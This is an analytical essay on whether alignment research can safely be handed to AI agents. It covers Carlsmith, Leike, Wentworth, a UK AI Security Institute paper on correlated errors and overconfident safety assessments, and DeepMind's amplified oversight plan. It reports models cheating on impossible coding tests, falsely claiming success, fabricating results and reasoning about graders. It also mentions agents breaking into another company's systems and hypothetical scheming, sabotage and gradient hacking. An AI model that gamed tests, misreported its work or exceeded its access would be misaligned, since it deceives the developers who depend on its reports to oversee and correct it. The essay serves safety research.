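**Conceptual research** is work that reviewers have to judge before any experiment or proof can settle it. They reach a view by thinking and arguing, and don't get to see the answer afterwards. For example, a developer might ask whether the evidence about a new model makes a sound safety case for using it as an alignment researcher. Experiments supply much of the evidence, but reviewers still have to decide whether the tests covered the right dangers and whether the argument holds together, and they can only do that by looking for flaws. Carlsmith compares such work to philosophy, futurism and some political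 debate, where people disagree widely and for a long time.

Research can change class as it becomes easier to test. Carlsmith counts iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling as conceptual work because researchers could do little to test them when they first appeared in 2018. If someone proposed them today, they would count as empirical work. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

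A single paper can belong to two classes, because the class of a claim depends on whether it can be tested before someone has to rely on it. The claim that a certain kind of training hides cheating in the models tested is normal science. The claim that it would also hide cheating in a much more capable model can be tested only once that model exists, and a developer may need to know beforehand. On Carlsmith's definition, the claim is conceptual when the developer has to rely on it.

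In response to a similar worry, Carlsmith argues that people often make good predictions about cases they haven't tested. For example, he can be confident, before handing Bob a butcher's knife, that Bob won't stab him. The comparison works because Bob is the same person with or without the knife, but a more capable model may differ from the models researchers have studied. Carlsmith agrees that new capabilities can bring new problems, and he expects researchers to be able to study the new systems too. That helps only if they do so before anyone depends on the prediction.

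Carlsmith argues that to get top-human-level conceptual research out of an AI system, people need to be able to recognise good work, which is a lower bar than knowing whether its conclusions are true. Philosophers, for example, often agree on what counts as a good argument even when they disagree about the answer. He still finds the level of agreement low enough to be a reason for pessimism. The lower bar is also a poor fit for a safety case, because if the case is mistaken, arguing it well doesn't make deploying the model any safer.

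### Using experiments to improve judgement

Carlsmith's proposed way around this is to automate empirical alignment research first. His argument has three steps:

1. Automate empirical alignment research to the level of top human experts, using experiments to check the work.
2. Have the AI researchers run a huge number of experiments on the evaluation methods themselves, including scalable oversight and tools for understanding models.
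3. Use the improved methods to evaluate conceptual research, and so automate that too.

Carlsmith denies that this is circular. He argues that a company doesn't need to make many discoveries in physics to build an AI system that can do physics, and that it might similarly build one that can do conceptual alignment research without first making big conceptual advances. He is only cautiously optimistic, and allows that building an alignment MVP might take such advances.

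He suggests several experiments. Researchers could leave recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether people who had missed the mistakes can find them with AI help. They could ask models to forecast events that happened after their training data ended. They could also build a simulated civilisation, have AI systems predict its future, and run the simulation to check the predictions.

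The argument could fail at step 3, for the same reason that a method with a high PGR might not help with harder work. Each of these experiments relies on an answer that somebody knows or will soon find out, and nobody has one for a safety case. Carlsmith concedes that such experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy and futurism, which are closest to conceptual alignment research. He suggests using narrower questions on which philosophers agree, and hopes that lessons from less conceptual fields will carry over.

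Planted mistakes have another weakness. In his 2023 talk, Leike described a similar test in which someone deliberately makes an AI system's answer worse and evaluators try to find the flaw, with or without AI assistance. An audience member objected that evaluators might learn to notice signs of tampering instead of bad reasoning. Leike agreed that the planted flaws should resemble natural ones, and said it was an open question how much this would matter in practice. It matters a good deal for alignment research, because nobody can deliberately plant a mistake that the whole field makes without recognizing it.

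Deciding to trust an evaluation method on questions without known answers is itself a conceptual judgement, and people have to make it before they can rely on the method. Carlsmith's argument still has some force, because judging one method carefully is much easier than judging thousands of AI-written papers unaided. But a mistake about the method would affect every paper people approved with it, and those errors would tend to be of the same kind.

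Carlsmith also considers what happens if the experiments show that even the best scalable oversight isn't very effective. Developers would then have to rely more on process-focused evaluation, which automated experiments could also improve. Failing that, the results would at least be evidence that the route is dangerous, which could help persuade people to slow down.

### Is checking easier than producing?

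Leike argued in his talk that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play as well, and people can choose a smartphone they could never build. He accepted that there are exceptions, mostly in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

His best example is a software bug. Bugs are hard to find in a large body of code, but if an AI assistant points to the faulty line and gives an input that makes the program fail, a programmer can quickly confirm the bug. Leike wants to treat alignment proposals the same way, with AI critics looking for flaws and people deciding whether the flaws are real. For harder research he would turn to recursive reward modelling, but he said he didn't know how to tell when people could trust the assistant, and called this a core open problem.

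The bug example shows that people can confirm a flaw once somebody has found it, but for a safety case, Leike also needs them to be confident that no serious flaw remains. Leike acknowledged that an assistant might not find every bug. With ordinary software, users can report the bugs that reviewers missed, and the company can fix them.

Some commenters on Leike's 2022 post feared that picking proposals because they look promising would mostly yield wrong ones. One imagined 2^200 proposals that look promising, of which only 2^100 are correct. A random pick from these would almost certainly be wrong, and picking the most promising one wouldn't help if the wrong ones look just as good.

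Those numbers are made up, and another commenter replied that the argument would apply equally to people. Human researchers also write proposals that have to look good, but their work isn't almost all persuasive nonsense. The answer was that people know something about how they arrived at their own ideas, so they don't have to judge a proposal only by how it looks. In Carlsmith's terms, human research comes with some process-focused evidence, and developers would need a replacement for it when AI systems do the work.

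John Wentworth made a different objection in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. Wentworth expects people who outsource alignment to be like the client, understanding too little to ask for the right thing or to notice that they haven't received it. They also can't improve by trial and error if they can't tell that anything is wrong.

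In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has proposed. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss hears that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer, although the answer has nothing to do with what will happen. The example is deliberately crude, and Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler. It shows how a correct process check can still leave people with a false belief if they don't understand what it ruled out.

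In the comments, Jonathan Paulson told Wentworth that this proves far too much, since people successfully outsource intellectual work all the time. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, could not have designed an iPhone alone. Wentworth replied that outsourcing usually works because the buyer could have done each piece of the work, or wants a fairly standard product that other experts can judge. His counterexample was his uncle, who runs a septic business and hired someone to write an app to track customers, which is a mess. Simon Fischer pointed out that nobody needs to know how to code to see that an app is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle would have needed to know how to code to choose a competent developer.

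Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, gave examples supporting Leike's side of the dispute. The Apollo 11 mission was very hard to engineer, but everyone could see that the astronauts had landed on the Moon and come back. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 were hard to develop, but a conventional trial was enough to show that they worked. Louis XV of France, by contrast, could not have bought a smallpox vaccine with all his money, partly because his doctors had no standard way to test whether a treatment worked.

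DirectedEvolution agreed with Wentworth that alignment is in the same state as eighteenth-century medicine, with no reliable way to verify a solution. Leike and Wentworth differ less than their examples suggest. A Moon landing ends in an event that anybody can recognise, and research in Carlsmith's number-go-up class often does too. Wentworth is thinking of conceptual questions, where nobody wants to risk the event that would settle the matter. Leike's claim is well supported for research that people can test, but his examples don't show whether it holds for conceptual research.

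Wentworth advises people to learn more about alignment, since even partial understanding makes them better clients. Carlsmith's plan to automate the empirical work first could make this harder. If AI agents do most of the experiments, people may get less of the practice that would teach them to judge the results.

A reviewer of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* took a position between the two. Like Leike, the reviewer thought it is easier to understand an idea than to invent it, but also that a reckless laboratory could get a reckless plan from its own AI. The reviewer thought outsourcing might help a more cautious laboratory that took one step at a time, considered each proposal at length, and had strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

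Some critics reject bootstrapping regardless of how this dispute turns out. They object that developers would be using an untried method on a problem of unknown difficulty, when failure could be catastrophic. They also doubt that companies would assign most of their automated researchers to alignment, since they now assign a small share of their human researchers to it.

Carlsmith shares the concern about resources, and worries more directly about shortages of time, computing power and effort than about alignment research being too hard to automate in principle. But he doesn't think it wise to count on alternatives to automation, such as a long global pause or whole brain emulation (detailed computer copies of human brains that could do the research instead). He thinks even developers with an alignment MVP would need to hold back capabilities progress to give it time to work.

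## The UK AI Security Institute's argument that review will miss systematic errors

Carlsmith is least optimistic about research that people can judge only by thinking and arguing. In May 2026, Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argued that automated alignment research involves such judgements throughout, including in its experiments. One of the four, Geoffrey Irving, had helped propose debate in 2018. They conclude that automated research could lead a developer to believe a dangerous model is safe even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

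### From one agent to the next

The institute pictures AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Agent N works with people on aligning its successor, Agent N+1. This research ends in an overall safety assessment, the estimated probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, and it helps to assess Agent N+2. The plan requires that Agent 0 is not scheming and that each step up in capability is small enough for the current agent to do the research needed to align the next one.

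Since Agent N+1 will do alignment research too, the assessment must also include an estimate of whether people will be able to evaluate that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. A mistake about one agent can therefore affect the assessment of every later one.

The assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If a developer estimates a 1% risk of scheming for each of a hundred models, about one of them should be scheming. A developer that has overlooked something can also arrive at 1%, and nobody can distinguish the two estimates by the number alone.

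Bowkis and colleagues focus on the case where the plan fails but the developer believes it has succeeded. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. A scheming agent could sabotage the research, or the agents and people together could fail to find a way to align the next model, in which case the developer would at least know that it had failed.

They single out three tasks on which human judgement is likely to be systematically wrong:

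- deciding what a test on a proxy, such as an honesty benchmark, implies about a model's alignment
- combining many results into one assessment
- steering the research, which includes deciding whether it covers enough ground

In the early stages, people would still do most of this, sometimes informally. Even a survey of research staff could be part of an assessment, and Anthropic ran such a survey for Claude Opus 4.6.

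### Errors in a single paper

If reviewers are too impressed by detectors that find deliberately planted flaws, an agent trained on their approval will learn to write papers that overstate what such detectors show, and the reviewers will approve them. A flaw in the training signal can therefore produce the same errors that later review is likely to miss.

Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI-written research would be worse. The most important is optimisation pressure. Developers train AI systems on human approval much more intensively than anyone trains a scientist. This training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining ones are those that reviewers miss. Human scientists also write to please reviewers, so this is a difference of degree, and nobody has measured how large it is.

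Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could read the name and realize it was being tested. Models can also pick up subtle clues about who wrote a text, so an agent could reveal a test through details that a reviewer would never think to check.

The first two reasons seem to conflict, because one predicts errors that look right to people and the other predicts errors that look strange. Both can hold if the strange errors are ones that nobody has learned to look for. But some strange errors are obvious, and the paper has no data on how many a reviewer would miss.

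The third reason is that agents can write far more papers than people can, which means more errors in total and less time to review each paper. People under time pressure tend to accept what a computer suggests. A larger body of evidence also has more hidden connections between its parts. The fourth reason is that these connections are likely to be stronger among papers by agents that share weights and training data.

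Finally, a method for aligning superintelligence might depend on arguments that people can't follow, because the arguments involve unfamiliar concepts or patterns that an AI system has found in more data than anyone could read. A developer who refused to rely on such arguments would avoid the errors hidden in them, but might also rule out the only methods that work.

The damage could spread further once agents design their own metrics. At present, people choose a measure such as PGR and agents try to improve it. If an agent designs a measure with a subtle flaw, every result that other agents get by optimising it will be affected by the flaw.

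### How often models cheat or claim false success

Bowkis and colleagues argue that models already make errors like these, such as convincing but false mathematical proofs, and make more of them on harder tasks. For the extreme case, impossible tasks, they cite system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 lied in 29% of samples about having completed one.

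Anthropic gives a model coding problems that have no honest solution and counts how often the model tries to cheat the tests that check its code. It then repeats the experiment with an instruction not to cheat. A blog post, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, reports the results for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and All Things How reports those for Opus 4.7. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, covers Claude Mythos Preview, which is more capable than the other three models.

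| Model | Cheating rate by default | Cheating rate with an instruction against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |

The default rate for the Opus models did not fall, but Opus 4.7 responded much better to the instruction. A laboratory can give its research agents that instruction, so 12.5% may be the more relevant figure for a careful laboratory. The test may also be small. All of these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would be consistent with forty attempts per run. If so, 45% and 37.5% differ by only three attempts.

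An instruction doesn't always reduce cheating. On impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its graphical interface, the instruction cut Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with it (31.6%) than without it (24%).

The 29% figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. GPT-5.5 was clearly worse than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex, for which OpenAI reports rates of 7% and 10% on the same task. However, GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive on Apollo's other tests of covert action, so the 29% is a poor guide to how often it lies in general.

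Such rates also depend heavily on what counts as a lie. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition of deception lowered GPT-5's rate on the Impossible Coding Task from 57% to 2.1%. The 45% and 29% figures aren't comparable because they come from different tests of different behaviour.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. But the company lists five examples in which the model fell short of human researchers. Two involved fabrication, and in two others the model skipped an easy check. Anthropic also noticed that the model tended to reason about how its work would be graded, which is worrying if graders are the main safeguard.

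Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes the model as the company's most aligned so far on an automated audit. It also reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. The contents lists of the two cards include no test on impossible coding tasks, so the series in the table seems to stop at Opus 4.7.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 in agentic coding. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the model, did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results, in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. This rate is far lower than the rates on impossible tasks, but an automated research programme would run a very large number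 of tasks.

Cheating can also make evidence about what a model can do unreliable. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can handle, measured by the time it would take a person. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

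Cursor, which makes a code editor, built an agent to audit how models solved the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Opus 4.8 retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out in 63% of its successful solutions. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor blocked access to the fixes. The audit relies on an AI judge and Cursor's own definitions, but the drop in score independently supports its finding.

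All of these figures describe cheating that somebody caught. On an impossible task, the testers know in advance that any claim of success is false. The rates are good evidence that models will falsely claim success, but they don't measure how often a false claim gets past people who don't know the answer. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

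### Errors in combining sound papers

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine Agent N writing ten papers, each with some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten might rely on the persona selection model, a theory of why AI systems behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, all ten lose their value.

They give no numbers for this case. The ones below are invented for illustration. Suppose that before reading the papers, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the new model is scheming. Each paper reports a test that gives a favourable result with probability 0.8 if the model is not scheming and 0.4 if it is. A favourable result is therefore twice as likely from a safe model, and ten independent ones multiply the odds by 2 ten times:

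odds of not scheming = (0.8 / 0.2) × 2^10 = 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 to 1

This leaves a probability of scheming of about 0.02%, which looks extremely safe.

Now suppose all ten tests rely on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. If it is false, the tests can't detect scheming at all, and each gives a favourable result with probability 0.8 either way. The chance of ten favourable results is then:

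- if the model is not scheming: 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107
- if the model is scheming: 0.9 × 0.4^10 + 0.1 × 0.8^10 ≈ 0.0108

The probability of scheming after ten favourable papers is:

(0.2 × 0.0108) / (0.2 × 0.0108 + 0.8 × 0.107) ≈ 2.5%

This is about a hundred times higher than before, although the papers report the same results. More papers of the same kind barely change it:

| Favourable papers | Probability of scheming if the papers are independent | Probability of scheming if they share the doubtful assumption |
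|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.46% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.44% |

After ten papers, almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false, and another test that relies on it can't reduce that risk. One more paper that doesn't rely on the assumption, but is otherwise just as informative, would cut the risk from about 2.5% to 1.2%, a much larger reduction than ten more papers that do rely on it could achieve. An automated programme that runs huge numbers of similar experiments could therefore add very little safety evidence after the first few.

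The answer also depends on the assumed 10% chance that the shared assumption is false. If the developer puts that chance at 1%, the ten papers leave a risk of about 0.3%, and at 30% they leave about 7%. Usually no experiment can measure this chance, so someone has to choose a number. The developer may not even realise that the papers share an assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to three sources: agents share weights and training, human reviewers share biases, and papers share methods and concepts. Some correlations are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others appear only in larger groups of papers. As an analogy, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records each result and whether the two match. Knowing one of these three facts doesn't help predict another, but knowing two determines the third. A reviewer who compared papers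 only in pairs would miss a pattern like this.

Correlations can also appear suddenly. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical strategy in which a model manipulates how its training changes it. Many papers might reasonably assume that today's models can't do this. If Agent N+1 can, that assumption fails in all of those papers at once, and an assessment that treats them as independent will be overconfident.

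One way to avoid the problem is to have an agent pick out a few key papers and assess only those. This would leave fewer correlations to work out, but people would have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

### Why trial and error may not correct the mistakes

Science usually corrects its mistakes because researchers who build on a wrong idea find that it fails and revise it, as happened with the aether. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. Even when it works, a field can become less reliable for a while. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research could be mostly wrong at a given moment without anyone being able to tell.

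Alignment researchers can't count on trial and error, because a developer may deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that agents have to be reliable on these tasks the first time. It also expects the tasks to become harder, because more capable agents will design more elaborate experiments and misaligned models will have more strategies available.

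This part of the argument depends on failures being either hidden or disastrous, and so far many have been neither. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company learned about their behaviour and tightened its controls. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models tend to write out what they intend or do something obviously deceptive. Developers can therefore learn from failures today, and the disagreement is about how long that will last. Small, visible failures could lead a developer to correct its methods before a serious one occurs. But they could also end without warning if a more capable model stopped writing out its intentions, and the developer might wrongly conclude that it had fixed the problem.

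### Why current oversight methods do not solve this

Bowkis and colleagues first consider ways to improve human judgement directly. A developer could choose and train its reviewers carefully, make agents point out their important decisions, or use the Delphi method, a structured process for pooling expert opinion. They think these measures would help, but not enough. The main alternatives are to train agents on easier tasks and rely on their skills transferring to harder ones, or to use scalable oversight.

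Debate, recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification all make a hard judgement easier by splitting it up, but some of the pieces still need judgement. For example, assessors might have to judge how relevant an experiment on one model organism is to Agent N+1. Experts could disagree about that, while the original proposals rely on one person being able to give a clear and correct answer to each piece. Splitting the task is still useful if the pieces are easier than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

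The other difficulty is putting the pieces back together. Debate was designed for deductive arguments, in which a wrong conclusion means that at least one step is wrong, so a judge can focus on the step that the debaters dispute. In a safety assessment, each piece gives a probability, and the right way to combine these probabilities depends on how the pieces are related.

Using the invented numbers above, suppose a judge looks at each of the ten papers separately and makes no mistakes. The judge allows for the 10% chance that the assumption is false, and works out that a scheming model would pass any one test with probability 0.44 (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8). If the judge then combines the ten answers as though they were independent, the probability of scheming comes out at about 0.06%, roughly forty times too low. Checking the individual judgements again would not reveal the error, because each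 of them was right.

Recursive reward modelling has the same gap, because it has no rule for how much the AI helpers' doubts overlap. The helpers may be copies of the same model, in which case their mistakes overlap too.

A debater could point out that all ten papers rely on one theory, and a good judge would then trust them less. This would help, since many shared assumptions are obvious once somebody mentions them. But the judge would still have to decide how much less to trust the papers, and two debaters trained the same way might both overlook the assumption.

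Engineers who write safety cases have a partial solution in Bayesian belief networks, which map how claims depend on one another and attach probabilities to the connections. A developer could use one to do the calculation above for hundreds of papers, but it would include only the dependencies that somebody had thought of.

### Pfau's exchange with Leike

Jacob Pfau, another of the paper's four authors, raised these concerns with Leike in the comments on Leike's blog. Both are optimistic that AI will soon speed up alignment research. Pfau thought errors in judgement were a more serious obstacle than whether models have good enough research taste on average.

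He argued that people can trust science because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of a field's research, that protection would disappear. Leike agreed that this was a concern. He expected a period in which agents do more and more of the work while people still evaluate the important results, which would let them notice shared errors and change the agents' instructions to avoid them.

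This is a good answer for errors that people can recognise. Shared errors might even be easier to fix, because once someone finds one, a single change to the instructions could correct it in every copy of the agent. But the answer doesn't help if people have the same blind spot as the agents, which is the case Bowkis, Pfau and their colleagues worry about most.

Pfau also doubted that anyone could isolate and check the judgement calls. An agent that writes a codebase makes dozens, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. Leike replied that most of these calls arguably don't matter much. He is probably right, but a reviewer would need to know which ones do, and a call that matters can look as unimportant as the name of a test file. Leike conceded that getting models to perform better on fuzzy tasks is one of the biggest weak points of the plan, and that researchers had not made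 much progress on it.

Pfau's third point was that models' judgement may get worse as they go beyond human ability. There are many human examples of how to explain a proof or lay out a clear graph, but none for superhuman work, so developers would have to rely more on people's preferences. Leike answered that a human-level alignment researcher doesn't have to go far beyond human ability, and that developers can collect examples of the work from alignment researchers and let the automated researcher work out how to go further.

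That fits Leike's idea of an alignment MVP, but the standard for an MVP is lower than the one in the paper. An agent that learns from alignment researchers will probably learn their systematic mistakes too. It would then be no worse than the researchers, which is enough for an MVP, but not if there may be no chance to correct the first over-optimistic assessment.

Pfau replied that he was more worried about models becoming too good in ways that people can't understand. An experienced scientist has a sense, hard to put into words, of which ideas are promising. A model that gets through many papers' worth of research in a week could develop a much stronger sense. People would have to let it steer the research without understanding its choices, or give up much of the productivity that made automation attractive.

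### Testing the premises

Much of the argument rests on empirical claims that nobody has tested directly. Researchers have not measured how often alignment experts misjudge what an experiment implies, or whether reviewers miss more errors in AI-written papers than in comparable human ones. They also don't know how strongly different AI agents' mistakes are correlated, or whether splitting up a safety assessment makes it easier to judge. The arithmetic of correlated evidence can be checked without experiments, but its importance depends on how often real papers share a doubtful assumption.

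Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to find out. Most require tasks that are hard to judge but have known answers. One source is work that experts can judge and non-experts can't, as in the sandwiching experiments of Bowman and colleagues. Another is research finished after a model's training data ends. Researchers could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from a partly finished project and compare how well the agent and people continue it. They could also have non-experts try to reproduce finished results with AI help, and vary how the teams review their work. Like the experiments Carlsmith suggests, these would test judgement only on questions with known answers.

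They also suggest a red-team exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with its own AI assistance, tries to find them. This would show which kinds of error get past which kinds of review, though only for errors that the first team knows how to make. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar plan, in which safety researchers would receive faulty outputs or a faulty model without being told about the faults. If they missed fairly simple flaws, they couldn't be expected to find subtle ones. The plan's author now thinks it mostly doesn't work in its current form and is no longer seriously pursuing it.

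Another proposal would shrink the body of evidence. An agent would periodically replace a large collection of papers with a few new ones that carry the same information. To score the new papers, a second agent would read only them and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. People could then read all the papers properly, and there would be fewer correlations to track. But the score rewards agreement with the originals, so if those all relied on a false assumption, the highest-scoring new papers would rely on it too. The proposal would help people catch this kind of error only if the assumption were easier to notice in the smaller set.

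The most direct test of aggregation would have agents forecast sets of related events, such as election results in different regions. Regional polls often err in the same direction, so a forecaster who treats them as independent will be far too confident. Agents could make many such forecasts, and their scores would show whether they had accounted for correlated errors. Poor scores would be a clear reason not to let the agents combine evidence about scheming, though good scores would not prove that they could do it well.

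## Google DeepMind's amplified oversight agenda

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The part on misalignment begins with getting good oversight, whereas OpenAI's goal in 2022 was to build an AI alignment researcher, with oversight as a way to get there. Shah and colleagues agree that developers should automate alignment research when they can, but they see automation as a way to speed up the research "rather than as the primary aim".

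The plan covers AI systems at least as capable as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Such systems could presumably do alignment research about as well as top human experts, so DeepMind's ideas for overseeing them should apply to automated researchers too.

### The standard DeepMind sets for oversight

Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to include habits the system learned in training but couldn't explain, similar to a person's unconscious biases.

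This leads to a principle they call informed oversight. If overseers knew everything the system "knew" when it produced its outputs, and were always right about which outputs to endorse, they could rule out misalignment. Amplified oversight is the less ambitious version, which deals with one output at a time. The aim is for a person to give feedback on a superhuman system's output that is as good as if that person:

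1. understood all the reasons the system had for producing it
2. had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision.

Nobody can meet this standard, but researchers can compare methods against it. In practice, the idea is to have AI systems reveal the reasons. In one of DeepMind's examples, an AI system writes a legal contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. If a second AI system finds a flaw in a few lines, a person can read those lines and quickly decide whether the flaw is real.

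The standard leaves out errors that the AI system doesn't know it is making. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that designs a new compound without realising how destructive it is. They call such cases "mistakes" and put them outside the scope of the plan, because they expect testing, staged deployment and other ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes unlikely. But they name novel scientific research and military use as the two settings where a mistake could most plausibly do severe harm.

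That exclusion matters a great deal for automated alignment research. Suppose the theory behind Bowkis and colleagues' ten papers is wrong and the agents don't suspect it. An overseer who understood everything the agents knew would believe the theory too. With unlimited reflection, the overseer would notice that the papers share an assumption, but would still have to guess whether it is true. Testing and staged deployment wouldn't settle the question either if nobody could safely observe the failure.

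Shah and colleagues describe two causes of misalignment. Even a perfect oversight signal would address only specification gaming, where the reward or training data encourage behaviour that the designers didn't want. The other cause is goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns an unintended goal that fits its training data and then acts on it in new situations. DeepMind would address this through robust training, which means searching for inputs on which the system might behave badly and training it on those as well. If the system turns out misaligned anyway, DeepMind would rely on monitoring and access controls that treat it as an untrusted insider.

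### Why the plan allows for very fast progress

Several assumptions shape the agenda. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing human ability, so they don't expect people to be able to oversee it without help from AI. They also find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030, and therefore favour methods that developers can quickly add to their existing training processes.

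The most important assumption for automated research is that AI may speed up AI development. To explain how, Shah and colleagues use a model from growth economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the amount of research effort:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If AI systems do all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the research they can do on the same hardware, then I grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each improvement then makes the next one come faster if λ is larger than β, while progress slows down if λ is smaller.

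For example, with the invented values λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 7%. If the two values are swapped, each doubling lowers it by about 7%. Small differences in λ and β, which are hard to measure, therefore determine whether growth runs away. Shah and colleagues call the evidence mixed and claim only that acceleration is plausible. The economists they cite disagree widely, and one, William Nordhaus, puts rapid acceleration a century or more away.

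If it happens, people would have very little calendar time to notice and respond to a new problem. Shah and colleagues conclude that work on reducing risks "must also ultimately be significantly accelerated through AI assistance".

Google DeepMind also assumes that progress is roughly continuous, so that gradual increases in computing power and research effort won't produce a sudden large jump in general capability. This lets developers test their methods on each model before building a somewhat more capable one. But the assumption doesn't limit how fast these steps follow one another. If a step that used to take a year takes a month, reviewers have only a month to find the flaws in the last safety assessment.

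### What DeepMind claims about AI safety researchers

Shah and colleagues write that their approach isn't mainly aimed at building an AI system that can do safety research, but "can be specialized to that purpose". They list as a limitation that their plan doesn't cover the possibility of automated researchers developing future safety measures, as a more exhaustive plan would.

Shah and colleagues come closer to a concrete proposal when they discuss training data. A model trained on a lot of text predicting that AI will be hard to align may learn to act as the text predicts, so developers could filter that text out. But a model that hasn't been trained on text about alignment problems may be worse at helping to solve them. They suggest training a separate version for alignment research, under stricter safety measures.

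None of these statements makes oversight a condition for automating safety research. The closest one is about science in general. Shah and colleagues imagine AI systems debating the best design for a carbon capture technology while expert scientists judge the arguments. They argue that solutions to such problems will also be complex, so people will have to get better at checking AI output to benefit most from superhuman AI. Their argument is that better oversight makes AI research more useful, not that developers should hold back research that people can't yet check.

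Shah and colleagues write that almost any alignment plan faces the difficulty of judging output from a system more capable than its overseers, and they expect to need AI help with safety research if progress accelerates. A developer who accepts both points has good reason to want oversight working before the acceleration starts, though Shah and colleagues don't make that a rule.

### The methods applied to one research paper

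The plan describes oversight methods for AI output of any kind. A hypothetical case shows how they would apply to alignment research. An AI agent has written a paper about a lie detector that reads a language model's internal activity. The detector caught 95% of the lies in the agent's tests, and the agent recommends using it to monitor the next model. A human reviewer has one afternoon to decide whether to accept the paper.

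**Critique** is the simplest form of help. Another AI system reads the paper and the code, and points out that every lie in the tests came from a model given the same instruction to lie. The detector may have learned to recognise that instruction. The reviewer can confirm from the data that the instruction was always the same, then ask for a test on lies told without it.

The critic could also be wrong, or raise a dozen points that sound serious but don't matter. In a **debate**, the agent that wrote the paper can answer the critic. For example, it might reply that it also tried 200 lies told without the instruction, and the critic might respond that all 200 came from one small model. The reviewer then has a narrower dispute to settle. Shah and colleagues planned to concentrate on debate because of its theoretical properties, and were less hopeful about generalization from weak supervision.

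Neither debater knows whether the detector will work on the next model. Amplified oversight can still be useful, because the agent may well know that its evidence doesn't support its recommendation. A good oversight signal would penalise the agent for making the recommendation anyway and reward it for admitting the uncertainty. But the developer still has to decide whether to use the detector.

Because a person can't spend an afternoon on each of ten thousand papers, Shah and colleagues propose cheaper AI judges that **ask for guidance** when they are unsure. They treat this as a separate part of the plan because a judge can pass on a hard case, whereas amplified oversight must always produce a verdict. A judge might approve a routine replication of the detector result on its own but send the recommendation about the next model to a person. A related technique, active learning, would select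 the papers where a human verdict would teach the judge the most, typically uncertain or important ones.

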